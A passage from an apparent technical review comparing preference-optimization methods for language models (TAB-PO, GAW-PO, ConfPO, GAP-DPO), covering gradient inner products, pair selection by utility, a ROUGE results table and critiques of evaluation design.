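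Fodeh and colleagues built 60% of the rejected outputs from mistakes the fine-tuned model made on validation data, and based the other 40% on ambiguities human experts had identified. On SciERC, the scientific dataset, TAB-PO raised the average F1 score over supervised fine-tuning by 7.9 points for relations between entities and by 10.1 points for coreference (finding different mentions of the same thing). Across both datasets and all six models, it beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons, and all three losses were on locating spans of text.

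They also measured how gradient size was distributed across different kinds of tokens. TAB-PO directed a larger share of the update than DPO and its variants to the tokens that determine whether a record is correct, and a smaller share to braces and field names. This supports their explanation of the gains, but it does not show whether the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses became less similar.

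GAW-PO predicts which penalties will harm the chosen response, but it does nothing if a chosen token loses probability for another reason, such as interference from other pairs. TAB-PO responds to low probability whatever the cause, but only once a token is below the threshold, and it may support a token even when no penalty would lower its probability. Results were worse when the threshold was too permissive or too restrictive, so adding more supervised training on the chosen response would not have been enough.

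### Choosing pairs by their effect on utility

Developers can also change the inner product by choosing which responses to pair. CHES filtering removes risky pairs from an existing dataset. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds new pairs from several responses to the same prompt. Its method, GAP-DPO, trains models to imitate a particular user's writing, where preference labels are rare. The model writes ten candidates for each prompt, and a utility function q scores each one, for instance by its overlap with what the user wrote.

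The best pair would be the one whose DPO step increases the model's expected utility the most. Jin and colleagues estimate the gradient of expected utility from the two responses themselves and take its inner product with the DPO step. If the model that wrote the candidates is close to the current one, the result is a positive factor times

q_w |g_w|² − q_l |g_l|² − (q_w − q_l) g_w · g_l

This is the change in the chosen log-probability multiplied by the chosen response's utility, plus the same product for the rejected response. Gradient entanglement therefore directly affects a pair's value. If both gradients have norm G, the expression becomes (q_w − q_l) G² (1 − ρ). A pair with a utility gap of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.8 is then worth 0.06G², less than the 0.09G² for a pair with a gap of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.1.

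The estimate is less reliable when the norms differ. In the worked example with norms of 3 and 5 and ρ = 0.8, the two log-probabilities change by −3 and −13. With utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated benefit is −5.4, so the pair looks harmful. Subtracting 0.4 from every utility leaves the true gradient of expected utility unchanged, because every response's utility falls by the same amount. But the estimate becomes 0.1 × (−3) − 0.1 × (−13) = +1.0, so the pair looks helpful. With only two responses, the sign of the estimate is not dependable without a sensible baseline. Subtracting the average of the two utilities makes the estimate equal to half the utility gap times the growth in margin. This is never negative in DPO, but it still depends on the gradient similarity.

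GAP-DPO does not use any of this information when it selects pairs. Jin and colleagues consider gradients too expensive to compute for every candidate, so they assume that the inner product is about zero and the norms are about equal. The selection rule then reduces to

σ(−z) × (q_w − q_l)

where z is β times an estimate of the pair's margin, so that pairs the model already separates count for less. A simpler version uses the utility gap alone.

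The GAP-DPO paper says that different responses from large models have low cosine similarity, but it reports no measurements of it. As noted earlier, the inner product averages to zero over a model's own samples, but GAP-DPO deliberately picks pairs that are far from typical.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and the 50 most suitable users for each dataset. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a generated text shares with the user's own.

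| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, user's text against a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, samples chosen by the model's own implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| DPO, utility gap with the margin factor | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

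Pairs chosen by utility gave the best ROUGE-1 scores on all four datasets. However, the utility function in these experiments was also ROUGE, so GAP-DPO was evaluated with the same measure it used to choose its training pairs. Results on METEOR, another measure of word overlap, were mostly similar, but on book reviews DPO with random samples scored higher, at 0.314 against 0.299. The full method generally did well in a check with GPT-5 as the judge, but this covered only five abstracts.

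The results provide very little evidence about gradient similarity, because the utility gap alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Selecting the pair with the largest gap also makes the best of the ten candidates the chosen response, and Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap itself.

Testing the full expression would be practical on these datasets. Ten backward passes per prompt would give the norms and the inner products for all 45 pairs. The largest dataset has 3,555 prompts, so this would take about 36,000 passes. The models were trained with small adapters, so each gradient would have far fewer entries than one for the full model. Comparing pairs chosen by the full expression with pairs chosen by utility alone would show whether the inner product adds anything useful.

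### Weights that age and tests that do not overlap

GAW-PO calculates its weights once, from the model before DPO. Gradients change during training, so a token whose gradient was aligned with that of the chosen response at the start may not be aligned later. This problem should be worst at β = 0.002, where the model can move furthest from its starting point, but GAW-PO did best there. Either the inner products keep their signs longer than expected, or the general reduction in the penalty accounts for most of the gain. The result with uniform weights favours the second explanation.

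Updating all the weights would require a second round of scoring, which would raise the total for one run from about 103 GPU-hours to 166. A single round already takes more GPU-hours than training. To check whether the weights are out of date, one could rescore 5% of the pairs with the trained model, which would take about three GPU-hours, and count how many tokens had changed sign. ConfPO and TAB-PO avoid the problem because they use the model's current probabilities at every step. GAP-DPO also fixes its pairs in advance. Jin and colleagues tried generating and selecting new pairs after every epoch, but saw no clear benefit on the two datasets they tested.

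The published scores cannot show which method is best, because the tests barely overlap. The GAW-PO experiments used one model, one preference dataset and benchmarks with checkable answers. ConfPO's main results come from open-ended questions judged by a language model, TAB-PO's from extracting records, and GAP-DPO's from imitating users. Training the same model on the same pairs with GAW-PO and with ConfPO, with equal tuning for each, would show whether the sign of the inner product is worth computing.
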